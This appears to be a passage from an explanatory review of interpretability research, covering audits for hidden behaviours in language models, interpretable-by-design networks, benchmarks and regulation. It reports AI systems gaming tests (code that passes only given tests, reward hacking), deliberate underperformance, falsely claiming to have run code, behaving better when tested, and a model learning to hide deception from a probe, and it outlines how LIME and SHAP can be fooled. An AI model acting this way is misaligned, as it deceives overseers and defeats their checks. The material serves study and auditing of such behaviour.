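Finally, an agent can have the right evidence and still not form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. One of its SAE features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong hint, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code, and they missed the cheating.

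Similarly, people in the heatmap studies often couldn't use explanations that scored well on automatic tests. But the gap depends on the investigator as well as the tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and a stronger agent might have followed up the programming clue.

The quality of the tool also matters a lot, so it would be a mistake to dismiss a whole approach because its first version failed. Honesty steering was the worst tool in the table, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found hidden behaviours in 83–91% of runs with an improved version. On the same models, the original version scored 35–39% and an agent with no steering scored 42–44%. These models were trained on documents and are the easier half of the benchmark, and the best prompting tool does about as well on them as the improved steering.

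### Training a model to describe itself

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of models, then trained one small set of extra weights that makes any of these models describe its own behaviour. With this adapter, the agent had a success rate of 59% on AuditBench models, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best interpretability tool in their comparison. The corrected AuditBench figures put raw text continuation at 58.0%, so most of the adapter's lead may have disappeared. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

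The researchers also tried the adapter on a public replica of the model from the 2025 game. Across 100 questions, the replica described 16 of its 52 behaviours, up from two without the adapter. It never said that it was trying to please reward models, so these answers alone would not have won the original game, which required identifying the root cause.

False alarms are a serious problem. For two models trained to do badly on tests deliberately, 33.0% of the adapter's responses reported this behaviour, but so did 15.8% of its responses for AuditBench models that did not behave this way. If one model in 100 had the behaviour, a single report of it would be right only about 2% of the time. An auditor would have to collect many responses and compare the rate of such reports with the rate for models known not to have the behaviour.

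### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Companies usually make a new model by training an older one further, so an auditor can look for what changed. This is called model diffing. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do it by comparing the two models' logits for each possible next token:

Δ(token) = logit in the fine-tuned model − logit in the original model

They run both models on ordinary web text, record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and count how often each token makes the list. By default, they use the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts. If "chocolate" is among the 100 biggest increases at 9,000 of these 30,000 positions, even though the texts have nothing to do with food, then part of the extra training probably concerned chocolate.

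Without a description of what to look for, the method found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 behaviours in the replica from the 2025 game. "Chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language that is the subject of another planted bias) both ranked in the top ten, and the method also found several spellings of "AI", a clue to the theme that links the behaviours. But the researchers already knew the behaviours when they matched tokens to them, and many of the matches would give an auditor only a lead. For example, they counted "math" as a match for reassuring users that maths can be difficult, which no auditor would guess from that word alone.

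The choice of text also affects what diffing finds. A planted preference for colours in Spanish answers did not show up with English text, but diffing with Spanish and multilingual texts produced colour words, which match that preference.

Diff Mining needs only the models' outputs, so it would suit outside assessors who can't inspect the weights. Other methods compare activations. One of these, from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), needs a clean reference model and ordinary text, but no description of the behaviour or its trigger. If the reference model has the same fault, the comparison won't reveal it.

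### Are planted behaviours realistic?

Training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave unusually obvious traces. Minder and colleagues, whose work Kocher and colleagues build on, argue that models trained this way are too easy to detect to be realistic tests. Mixing unrelated text into the training data is closer to ordinary practice, and it makes the method by Minder and colleagues less effective. Diff Mining outperformed that method at every mixture tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part narrow training data. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that obvious traces may also make AuditBench too easy. In other respects it may be too hard, since few real models have been deliberately trained not to confess.

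The best check is to look for behaviours that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this by training models on open examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a fraction of the adjustable weights. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up faster. They measure:

Recovered elicitability = (behaviour score after limited training) / (behaviour score after full training)

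Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run, but only on prompts that are hard to find. With 5% of the weights trainable, this behaviour scored 0.64, while lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs both scored 0.00. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ordinary safety training probably makes a model resist recommending drugs whether or not it has a hidden tendency to do so. A second experiment, on Google's Gemma 3 27B, is more convincing. This model tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and it learned to do so openly with 15–25% of the weights trainable, whereas two similar models without the tendency did not.

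The method also distinguished models showing each of seven AuditBench behaviours from the original model. Kane and colleagues chose the models for this test by how clearly they showed their behaviour, so the result probably doesn't cover subtler cases. An auditor has to guess the behaviour in advance, though not what triggers it. Nobody has yet compared the method with simpler ones in a realistic audit.

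Anthropic says natural language autoencoders helped researchers find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages. This is good evidence that the tool is useful, because the researchers could check the cause, but the model wasn't concealing the behaviour. Evidence about concealed behaviour is harder to check. On a standard coding benchmark, the tool's descriptions suggested that Claude recognised 26% of the problems as tests. The rate in real conversations was under 1%, which is a helpful baseline, but no one can independently confirm what the model recognised. The descriptions sometimes contain plainly false claims about the text, and false claims about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch.

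Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that results on all of their tests improved early in training, but some later got worse even as the descriptions allowed better reconstruction of the activations. Reconstruction is therefore an imperfect proxy here, as it is for SAEs. The paper also cites a study in which these tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Auditors need to make such predictions to know what a model will do in a new situation.

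## Must a more interpretable network be less accurate?

No one has shown that a more interpretable network must be less accurate. On tabular data, such as medical records or loan applications, interpretable models can be nearly as accurate as the best opaque ones. In language models, the main methods for building in interpretability have so far required extra computing power, reduced accuracy somewhat, or done both.

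A network built to be interpretable might be less accurate because building it that way means restricting its design or training. Explaining a finished network with a heatmap or a neuron description doesn't affect its accuracy, because it doesn't change any weights. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, says that review papers have "universally failed" to distinguish the two approaches. An explanation of a finished network may misdescribe it, while an interpretable design is supposed to make the explanation part of the calculation.

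### Measuring the trade-off

Suppose researchers train four networks for the same task and score each one for accuracy and interpretability (the numbers are invented):

| Network | Accuracy | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 40 |
| B | 90% | 70 |
| C | 88% | 65 |
| D | 85% | 80 |

B beats C on both scores, so there is no reason to choose C. The other three networks have the best attainable pairs of scores, and a line through them is called a Pareto frontier. Moving along it from A to B gains 30 points of interpretability and loses two points of accuracy. But if someone later trains a network with 92% accuracy and an interpretability score of 75, that loss will no longer be necessary. A measured frontier reflects only what known methods can do, so it can't prove that a trade-off is unavoidable. One network that scores well enough on both can prove that a trade-off is avoidable,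 though only for that task and that measure of interpretability.

Researchers often simplify the question by fixing accuracy and comparing interpretability, or the reverse. The rotation experiment on AlexNet, for example, removed most of the concept detectors without changing any predictions. The comparison also depends on what else is fixed, since two networks may be equally accurate only because one had a hundred times as much computing power.

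### The arguments on each side

Requiring networks to be interpretable excludes some of them, so the best network that meets the requirement can't fit the training data better than the best network overall. It will fit worse if all the best networks are excluded. Some tasks may also have no short, accurate description. For example, nobody has written a compact rule for recognising a dog from pixels. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) accept that capable language models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

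Rudin has argued since 2019 that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is largely a myth for the decisions where interpretability matters most. Noise in records of human behaviour limits how accurate any model can be, so many quite different models perform nearly equally well. The larger this group is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Rudin's best-known example is a list of three if-then rules that predicted re-arrest in Florida about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. Interpretability can also raise accuracy, because people who understand a model can spot and fix errors in the data. Simple models are also less able to memorise noise, which helps them predict new cases.

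I find no conflict between the logic of the first argument and Rudin's evidence, since one of the best models may well satisfy the rule.

The two arguments mostly apply to different data. Rudin's is strongest for tables of noisy data with a modest number of meaningful columns, and weaker for pixels and text, where a single input number means almost nothing by itself. It also shows only that a simple, accurate model probably exists, and someone would still have to find it.

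### Tables of data

Finding simple models can be slow. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. They tested nine methods on the 137 datasets that involved predicting a number and seven on the 79 that involved predicting a yes-or-no label, with four methods used on both. Methods that explicitly search for the smallest model took significantly longer to train, which the researchers call an "interpretability tax".

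Two methods generally did best at predicting numbers: explainable boosting machines, which learn a separate curve for each input and add up the results, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. For yes-or-no labels, no method consistently did best, and the properties of a dataset did not reliably predict which one would.

Billa and colleagues used parsimony as a proxy for interpretability, measured by the number of inputs with nonzero weights in a linear model and by the size of a decision tree. These counts are easy to compute and repeatable, and they make sense within one type of model, since a tree with seven nodes is easier to follow than one with 700. They don't work across types, because nobody knows how many tree nodes are as hard to understand as ten weights, and a method that predicts by finding the most similar past cases has neither nodes nor weights.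 The researchers acknowledge this, so they mainly compared the methods on accuracy.

Billa and colleagues list only methods they class as interpretable, so their comparison can help readers choose which of these to try, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using one. On that question, they cite earlier work by Kruschel and colleagues, which they consider strong evidence against a trade-off, though it focused on models that add up one curve per input.

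Two other 2026 papers compare interpretable designs with opaque models directly. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, started from a design in which a neural network writes a new linear model for every case:

Prediction = w₀(x) + w₁(x)x₁ + w₂(x)x₂ + …

The weights are supposed to show how much each input matters for that case, but many sets of weights give the same prediction. If the true function is y = x₁ + 3x₂, a case with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4 has y = 14. The correct weights are 1 and 3, but weights of 7 and 0 also give 14, as do 0 and 3.5. The original design penalised the total size of the weights to keep explanations short, which can favour incorrect weights. Here the total is 4 for the correct weights and 3.5 for the last pair, so the penalty would push training towards an explanation in which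 x₁ has no effect.

Hammer and colleagues added a penalty that makes the weights for one case also predict the network's output for similar cases. They tested it on artificial data with known effects:

| | Truth | Original design | With the new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on new data | 0.0100 (noise alone) | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |
| Effect of x₁ at one point | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Effect of x₂ at the same point | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |

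The original network was accurate but its explanation was completely wrong, so an interpretable design doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Correcting the explanation barely reduced accuracy here. On a suite of real datasets, the new penalty improved accuracy over the original design, and the researchers describe the results as highly competitive with leading opaque models. But the true effects in real datasets are unknown, so the researchers measured faithfulness there with the same quantity that the penalty trains the network to reduce.

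*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) gives a clearer estimate of how much accuracy is lost to interpretability. Its method fits one linear model to the whole dataset, then corrects it for each new case with a second linear model fitted to similar cases. Over 386 evaluations, it trailed TabICLv2, a large opaque network pretrained for tables, by an average of 1.1 percentage points. It beat CatBoost, a popular opaque method, in 266 of the evaluations (69%).

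A 1.1-point gap matters more on some tasks than on others. If the opaque network is 80% accurate, the interpretable one makes about 6% more errors, but if the opaque network is 98% accurate, it makes 55% more. The method also isn't fully transparent. TabICLv2 determines which past cases count as similar, and the linear models are trained to match its predictions. The final weights show how each input contributed to the score, but not why the weights have those values.

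### Language models with few connections

In an ordinary language model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to many others. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which most weights had to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

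They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did it well, holding everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The interpretability score was the typical number of connections in these circuits. At the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than a dense model's.

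Circuit size is only a proxy for how understandable a circuit is, so the researchers also worked through three circuits by hand. The one for quotation marks needs nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type.

The circuit for closing nested lists measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. If that is right, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Both the circuit and the full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is much better evidence of understanding than a circuit's size. But the researchers picked these three tasks because they looked simple, and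 each took about a day of work.

Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed, zeros included, shrank the circuits but raised the loss. Adding more weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed shrank the circuits and lowered the loss. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to use. Better software would help, but they don't expect it to close the gap, because chips are much faster at multiplying full blocks of numbers than scattered ones.

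In the same paper, however, training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. The researchers also tested how well the circuits worked when each neuron could only be on or off, which would make the neuron simpler to explain. By this noisier measure, models with more nonzero weights tended to do better, the opposite of the result for circuit size. Whether sparsity improves interpretability therefore depends partly on the metric.

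*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of dense models.

These are small models, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train a leading model this way, and suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. In two early tests, changing one activation in the sparse model and translating the change shifted the dense model's output in the expected direction, strongly in one test and less so in the other. If this works at scale, the dense model would keep its accuracy, but the sparse model would again be an explanation of the dense model that might be wrong.

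### Many neurons, few active

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, restricted the activations instead of the weights. Their five-layer model, trained on simple children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer but lets only the eight strongest fire on each token. GPT-4o-mini described 100 neurons, then used each description to pick out the texts on which the neuron fires:

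| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0.500 | – |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The researchers report that the sparse model scored 43% higher than the dense model with the same loss. Its margin above the guessing rate of 0.5 is about 3.5 times the dense model's (0.366 against 0.105). The intervals reflect the choice of neurons but not variation between training runs, because every model used the same random seed. Features of random networks can also score well on this kind of test.

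The sparse model matches the dense one's loss only because it has eight times as many neurons. From 35 models of different widths and sparsities, the researchers estimated that:

Loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Here M is the width of the MLP layers, as a multiple of the model's basic width of 256, and K is the number of neurons allowed to fire. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers about 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. That is a much gentler trade-off than the one for sparse weights, though the two studies used different tests. Nobody knows whether it holds for models that do more than write children's stories. (Extra width isn't always necessary, either. Cammarata's redesigned InceptionV1 had far more readable neurons than the original at the same size.)

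The circuits are small too. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to keep 95% of the model's probability for "eat". For 14 of 15 other prompts, the researchers reached the same level with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. Each circuit explains only one prediction, though, and setting all other neurons to zero, as the researchers did, can make faithfulness scores misleading.

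### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model predicts only from concepts that people have named. A network for identifying birds might first score a photograph for "red wings" and "hooked beak", then choose the species from those scores. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the species, and it penalises errors in both. If the last step is linear, people can see how much each concept contributed.

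How much accuracy a concept bottleneck loses depends on its list of concepts. If two species differ only in leg colour and the list doesn't include legs, scores that reflect only the listed concepts can't distinguish them. But a score can also carry information about something other than its named concept. For example, the network might give "red wings" a score of 0.91 for birds with yellow legs and 0.93 for birds with grey ones. This is called leakage. It restores accuracy, but the explanation still refers only to wings. A bottleneck that appears to lose no accuracy may therefore be leaking.

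*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The number attached to "sports" would correctly predict the effect of changing that concept, but the label would be incomplete. One remedy is to train the final step on the correct concept labels instead of the network's own scores, so that it can't learn to use information hidden in those scores. Another is to add a separate channel for whatever the named concepts miss. This reduces the need to encode extra information in the named concepts, but the new channel has no labels.

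### Guide Labs' language model

The largest test of this approach is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs, described in a technical report by Madsen and colleagues. Just before the model chooses a token, it splits its internal state into three parts: about 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels, about 100,000 concepts it learned without labels, and a residual for everything else. The score for each possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

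Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the June announcement of the report, says Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of comparable models that had 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These are the averages over seven benchmarks:

| Model | Computing power relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 |
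| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 |

The other six average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is 11% behind, close to what Guide Labs says. But two older, weaker models pull that average down. LLaDA is the most similar in design, since both models fill in masked text instead of always predicting the next token. It is 10 points ahead, with about twice the computing power. After both were trained to follow instructions, LLaDA led by 21 points on a different set of six benchmarks, 54.7 to 33.6. Madsen and colleagues blame some of this gap on problems unrelated to interpretability, namely too little maths and code in the training data and a training schedule that hid too much of the text.

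A fairer test compares models that differ only in whether they have the concept module. The researchers trained such pairs at smaller scales, and Guide Labs concludes that the interpretable models trail by "a small fixed offset" but improve at the same rate as the ordinary ones. The report's figures don't quite fit that description. Loss is roughly proportional to computing power raised to a negative exponent, so equal rates would require equal exponents. The exponents were −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it for next-token models, and −0.053 and −0.072 for models like Steerling-8B. Over a thousandfold increase in computing power, those differences would shift the ratio between the two losses by about 7% and 14%.

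The steeper slopes favour the interpretable models, so there is no sign of a growing penalty. But Madsen and colleagues think the slopes are partly an artefact, because the concept module makes up about 89% of the smallest interpretable models and only 4% of Steerling-8B, which puts the smallest ones at an unusual disadvantage. The small-scale runs also used at most about a thousandth of Steerling-8B's computing power. From the smaller interpretable models, the researchers forecast a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72. Its loss was therefore fairly predictable, but this doesn't show how an ordinary model trained the same way would have performed.

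### How much goes through the concepts?

The small loss in accuracy is less surprising because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts fail to capture, so adding the three parts back together gives the original internal state. The module therefore doesn't have to remove any information. Extra training penalties and the occasional removal of the residual during training push the model to use its concepts.

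Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the February release post, reports that concepts account for over 84% of the contribution to each token, and that removing the residual from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But Madsen and colleagues report that training without a residual "sharply harms" ability in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending from four, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gets 25%, so training without the residual removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. This is probably the most direct evidence of a trade-off in the report, and it is why the researchers kept the residual.

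The 84% also includes concepts without human labels, so the share from labelled concepts may be much smaller. If labelled concepts contribute 1, unlabelled ones 7 and the residual 1, the concept share is 8/9, or 89%, although labelled concepts account for only a ninth of the total. The measure also ignores signs. If two concepts contribute +5 and −5 and the residual contributes +1, the concept share is 10/11, or 91%, even though the concepts cancel out and the residual determines the result.

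In a narrow sense, *Steerling-8B*'s concepts do affect its decisions, because their contributions are part of the sum that produces each token. A forum post about the release raised the concern that training a model to look interpretable could produce concepts with no such causal effect. Leakage is the more serious concern, because a "sports" concept that also carried information about gender could do well on all four measures of interpretability that Madsen and colleagues report. These are how well the model detects labelled concepts, how separate the labelled and unlabelled parts are, the concept share, and whether the words a concept most promotes match its label. All four improved with scale.

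Changing a concept and watching the output is a better test, and the results are mixed. Madsen and colleagues strengthened one concept at a time and had a language model judge whether the text expressed it and still read well. Before the model was trained for this purpose, the combined score was 1.02 out of 2, compared with 1.16 for asking for the concept in the prompt. Roughly a third of the concepts never took effect at any strength. Further training, partly on responding to such changes, raised the score to 1.15. All of these figures come from Guide Labs itself. An outside group could test for leakage by taking texts equally about sports and checking whether the strength of the "sports" concept predicts the gender of the people in them.

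## Do benchmarks make networks more transparent?

Benchmarks have helped researchers reject bad interpretability methods, but there is little evidence that they have made any widely used network more transparent. Benchmarks could do this in three ways. Researchers could use the methods that score best to study existing networks. Developers could choose network designs that score well. Auditors or regulators could set requirements, such as a minimum score that a model must reach before a bank can use it to approve loans.

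### Can researchers trust the rankings?

Keeping the best-scoring method makes sense only if it would also do best on other networks and at the task people want it for. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has studied a similar problem for ordinary benchmarks, which rank networks by accuracy. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning".

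The best evidence for benchmarks comes from ImageNet. Hardt's group made a dataset called ImageNot, which was as different from ImageNet as possible apart from its size and number of classes. People curated ImageNet carefully, whereas Hardt's group took ImageNot's images from a noisy web crawl and labelled them using only their captions. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that popular network designs ranked in the same order on both datasets, and that each design's relative improvement over earlier ones was also the same.

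*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that model accuracies change from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar. It concludes that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, not their scores.

Hardt's group also proved that a benchmark can rank networks correctly even if some of its labels are wrong. Suppose two networks answer yes-or-no questions, and someone flips 20% of the correct answers at random. A network that is 90% accurate will score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, and one that is 80% accurate will score 68%. Both scores are far too low, but the more accurate network still ranks higher because the wrong labels are unrelated to either network's mistakes. If the labels had come from the weaker network, it would have scored 100% and ranked first.

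Interpretability benchmarks often have errors of this harmful kind. For example, retraining tests favour blurred heatmaps, whether or not the blurring makes them more faithful. Rankings of interpretability methods also carry over much less well than rankings of image networks. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, the order of attribution methods varied a lot between networks, and in Chanin's audit, RAVEL's ranking of SAEs changed with the random seed.

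Ordinary benchmarks aren't always stable either. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues argue in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that many factors besides a method's merit can make it look superior, including which tasks a benchmark contains. This is compatible with the ImageNot result, because Hardt's group changed the images but kept the classification task. Interpretability benchmarks often change the task as well as the data, so the ImageNot result is a weak reason to trust them.

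Benchmarks are more convincing when they rule methods out than when they rank them. If a heatmap barely changes after someone randomises the network, or a tool can't find a mechanism that researchers built into the network, the problem is clear without a detailed ranking. Benchmarks can also show that a whole approach needs to be compared with a stronger alternative, as AuditBench did when prompting tools found more hidden behaviours than interpretability tools.

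### Designing a better benchmark

Hidden test data stops researchers from adjusting a method until it happens to score well. MIB's leaderboards use a private test set for this reason. SAEBench's TPP score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.021 between runs on the same SAE. If a researcher tried 20 equally good SAEs and reported the best result, it would be about 0.04 too high on average, which is large compared with the typical score of 0.094. Choosing the SAE on public data and scoring it once on hidden data removes this bias, but the score is still noisy, so the benchmark still has to report error.

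A hidden test set doesn't help if the metric rewards the wrong thing. To check the metric, researchers need reference answers, which usually come from artificial data or networks with a known mechanism. These are simpler than the networks people want to understand. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues that a score by itself measures, at best, performance on one dataset and one problem, and that broader conclusions need further assumptions. For a circuit-finding method, one such assumption is that circuits in language models are built roughly like those in the artificial networks. A sensible benchmark would therefore use artificial networks to reject methods and realistic tasks to test whether the remaining methods are useful.

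*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), finds that the field lacks widely accepted standards for benchmarks and evaluation. It points out that researchers score SAEs on reconstruction, circuits on how much behaviour they recover, and steering vectors on how much they change behaviour, even though people use all three to steer models. Papers also tend to report hand-picked examples, leave out failures, and skip simple baselines.

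Barez and colleagues propose testing every method on five properties:

| Property | What it means | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | A part's importance score matches the effect of changing that part | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
| Completeness | The explanation covers most of the behaviour | Share of prompts on which changing the identified parts matters |
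| Stability | The result survives a new random seed, new settings or a paraphrase | (Highest score − lowest score) / average score |
| Causal validity | The parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Share of performance lost when researchers ablate the parts |
| Human interpretability | People can use the explanation | People's accuracy at predicting the model with the explanation, minus their accuracy without it |

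Researchers would define the behaviour in advance, choose baselines such as random directions and single neurons, vary the seeds and settings, and report all five properties along with the failures. If they had followed these steps, they would have found many of the problems with SAE and circuit scores sooner.

Some of the formulas need work, though. The survey defines necessity as:

Necessity = 1 − (performance without the parts / performance with them)

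Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and ablating a circuit reduces it to guessing. The model has lost the ability completely, but if performance is measured by accuracy, necessity is only 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 0.44. Subtracting the 50% expected by chance from both accuracies would give the right answer, 1. Barez and colleagues say that their metrics aren't uniquely correct, that any pass marks may be arbitrary, and that testing all five properties could take too many resources for large studies.

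### Choosing designs that score well

Benchmarks can improve the networks themselves only if developers can compare two designs fairly and care enough about the result to give up something else. Fair comparison is already difficult. Colin and colleagues reversed the ranking of two image networks just by measuring how well participants scored without useful reference images.

Developers can raise interpretability scores when they try. Gao and colleagues did so with sparse language models, and Guide Labs built a language model around labelled concepts. There is no sign that aiming only for accuracy also improves interpretability, since newer image networks scored no better on it than a much older one in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues. The sparse models were small and needed far more computing power than ordinary ones, and neither project shows that a benchmark has changed the design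 of a leading model.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) discusses Goodhart's law, the warning that a statistical measure becomes less reliable once people compete on it. Researchers can overfit to a benchmark by building models that exploit quirks in its data. A developer optimising an interpretability score could also exploit quirks in how the explanation method works.

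Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Both methods rely on the classifier's responses to altered records, which often look unlike real ones. That allows a dishonest developer to hide a biased rule in three steps:

1. Train a small classifier to tell real records from altered ones.
2. When a record looks real, use the biased rule.
3. When a record looks altered, use a harmless rule instead.

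LIME and SHAP can mostly describe a harmless rule in a classifier that still makes biased decisions about real people. Researchers built such a classifier for criminal justice records. It based its decisions on race, but the explanations often pointed to an irrelevant feature. This happened more reliably with LIME than with SHAP. An auditor who compared the decisions for similar real people of different races would have a better chance of noticing the bias.

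Heatmaps can be just as easy to fake. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues made heatmaps show almost any pattern by changing the images too slightly for people to notice, while the network's output stayed about the same. The feature visualizations rigged to depict the Mona Lisa are a third example. In each case, the explanation became more reassuring or more striking, but people could learn less from it about the network.

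This can happen without anyone cheating. If journals and users prefer clear explanations, researchers will tend to develop methods that produce them, and Barez and colleagues warn that current practice rewards explanations for being persuasive instead of faithful. A network could also adapt during training. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception in its activations. The model could become honest, or it could learn to represent deception in a way the probe misses, and the probe's score would look equally good either way. Developers should therefore keep some interpretability tests out of training and use them only to check the result.

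### What regulators ask for

Benchmarks are harder to use for legal requirements than for rankings, because a legal requirement needs a score that means the same thing for different models. Hardt's results suggest that benchmarks are worst at providing such scores. A pass mark can also be far too easy to meet. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, points chosen at random scored 61% on the Pointing Game, so they would have passed if a regulator had required 60%.

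The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. People affected by some decisions can also ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither rule specifies an interpretability metric or a pass mark.

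Standards bodies have been similarly general. In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed four principles for explainable AI: a system should give reasons for its outputs, the reasons should make sense to its users, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system works, and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for. The third principle is faithfulness, but NIST did not set a minimum score for it.

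This caution is reasonable while researchers still disagree about the metrics, but it lets a company comply by supplying an explanation that nobody has tested. For now, a better rule would require companies to publish how they tested their explanations, including the score that a random or meaningless explanation got on the same model. Outsiders could then spot tests on which meaningless explanations also score well, and regulators would not have to choose one metric for every purpose.

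A requirement would also have to cover how companies report negative results. Barez and colleagues describe a team that finds "no deception circuit" after examining 30% of a model's computations. The circuit could easily be in the other 70%. They recommend that the team state what it searched, for instance by reporting that it found no such circuit among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores. Even this may claim too much, since nobody has a good way to measure what share of a large model's computations they have examined.

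### What companies and their assessors do

AI companies have started to use interpretability tools when they test new models, and some publish the results in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany a release. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, describes an experiment on whether the model behaved well only because it recognised it was being tested. Researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, and misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. This finding is useful and would have been hard to get from the model's answers alone, but it comes from one investigation, and readers can't use it to compare Claude with another company's model.

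In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would study its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will embed interpretability researchers and use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor training runs, debug them and improve alignment.

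Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's researchers built probes that detect this signal while the model is running. If the probes work on OpenAI's models, they could catch cheating early enough for researchers to fix the training.

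But this arrangement will do more for OpenAI's understanding of its models than for the public's. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Apollo Research, by comparison, plans two public reports that will include the questions it could not assess. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is getting help with interpretability but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

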